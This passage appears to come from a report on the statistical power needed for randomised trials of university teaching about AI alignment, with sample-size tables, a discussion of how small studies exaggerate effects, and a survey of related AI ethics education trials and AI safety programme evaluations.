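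If half the students skip the follow-up, each section provides ten answers instead of twenty. Ten answers from one section overlap less than twenty do, so the multiplier falls to 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Each group then needs about 568 answers, or 57 sections, rather than the 78 that doubling would give. The whole trial would have 114 sections and 2,280 students, and each audience would need its own trial.

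| Effect size | Students per group if independent | Sections per group, everyone answers | Sections per group, half answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 18 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 39 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 154 | 228 |

These numbers depend on the assumptions. The correlation is usually between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.10 the study would need 75 sections instead of 57. Doubling section size from 20 to 40 students cuts the requirement only from 39 sections to 29. Testing students at the start helps more. If their first scores explain 30 percent of the variation in their later ones, both within and between sections, the requirement falls from 57 sections to about 40. Treating all four outcomes as equally important would raise it to about 81, because the researchers would need a stricter threshold to avoid chance findings. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids this increase.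 Adding sections does not remove the bias that missing students cause.

Few published studies are close to this size. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of research on teaching health professionals in which the median study had 25 participants, and fewer than 1 percent of studies had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The Princeton technology ethics study is larger than most, but its comparison of 67 course students with 315 others has about the same statistical power as a comparison of two groups of 110. With one answer per student, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. It also covered a single course, so nobody can separate the effect of the syllabus from that of the lecturer.

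Small studies can exaggerate a real effect as well as miss it. If a course has a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and researchers compare two groups of 25, they have about a one in ten chance of a statistically significant result. A significant result requires a measured effect of at least 0.57, almost three times the real one. If journals favour significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated effects.

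An alignment trial with 114 sections is demanding but possible. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 42 instructors and 7,200 students, randomised by course. With as many instructors, an alignment trial would need each to teach about three sections. However, the instructors in the 2026 trial were testing ways to improve their own courses, and fewer may volunteer to give up four sessions to a topic they do not normally teach.

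### Trials already registered or under way

Several teams have begun randomised trials on related subjects, though none covers alignment or existential risk. The closest for university students is *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students*, which took place at three universities in Zhengzhou, China, from March to May 2026. Sixteen classes studied either an information ethics module or their usual material. A trial with eight classes of about 15 students in each group, and a correlation of 0.05 between students in the same class, can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 standard deviations or larger. Adjusting for students' scores on the first test would lower that threshold somewhat.

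Trials in Chinese middle schools are larger. *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI*, a conference paper from April 2026, describes a workshop trial with 1,500 pupils. Its summary reports that pupils and a principal saw a need for the workshop but gives no estimate of the effect. Zeyang Chen and colleagues registered *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* (2026), a trial of a 45-minute lesson with about 3,000 pupils in 60 classrooms. This trial is closest to the design that alignment teaching needs, because pupils earn tokens for tasks such as fact-checking AI-written text, and the researchers planned a follow-up at three months.

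The lesson, however, encourages pupils to see AI as a tool that extends their abilities, which is one of the two views that divide experts on AI risk. A rise in enthusiasm would count in the lesson's favour. The registration is also inconsistent, since it lists 25 classrooms per group instead of 30 and calls the lesson an "anti-fraud" module in one place.

Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, ran a trial of whether students could judge AI advice after their support was withdrawn. Xiong registered the trial only afterwards, so outsiders cannot confirm that the outcomes were fixed before the results came in. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial at Cornell on whether economic literacy changes people's beliefs about AI and the policies they support. Hillis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching postsecondary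 students about the ethics of artificial intelligence*, published a plan to review AI ethics teaching after secondary school. The review should show how much of that teaching has been evaluated.

Established AI safety programmes rarely publish a plan of this kind. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of the 17 programmes it examined had set its outcome measures before a cohort started. Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, has evaluated his programme in detail without publishing the results, and that outside evaluators would need an unusually deep knowledge of AI safety to improve on these evaluations. Judging whether a fellow's research matters may require that knowledge, but checking who found a planted fault in a project does not.
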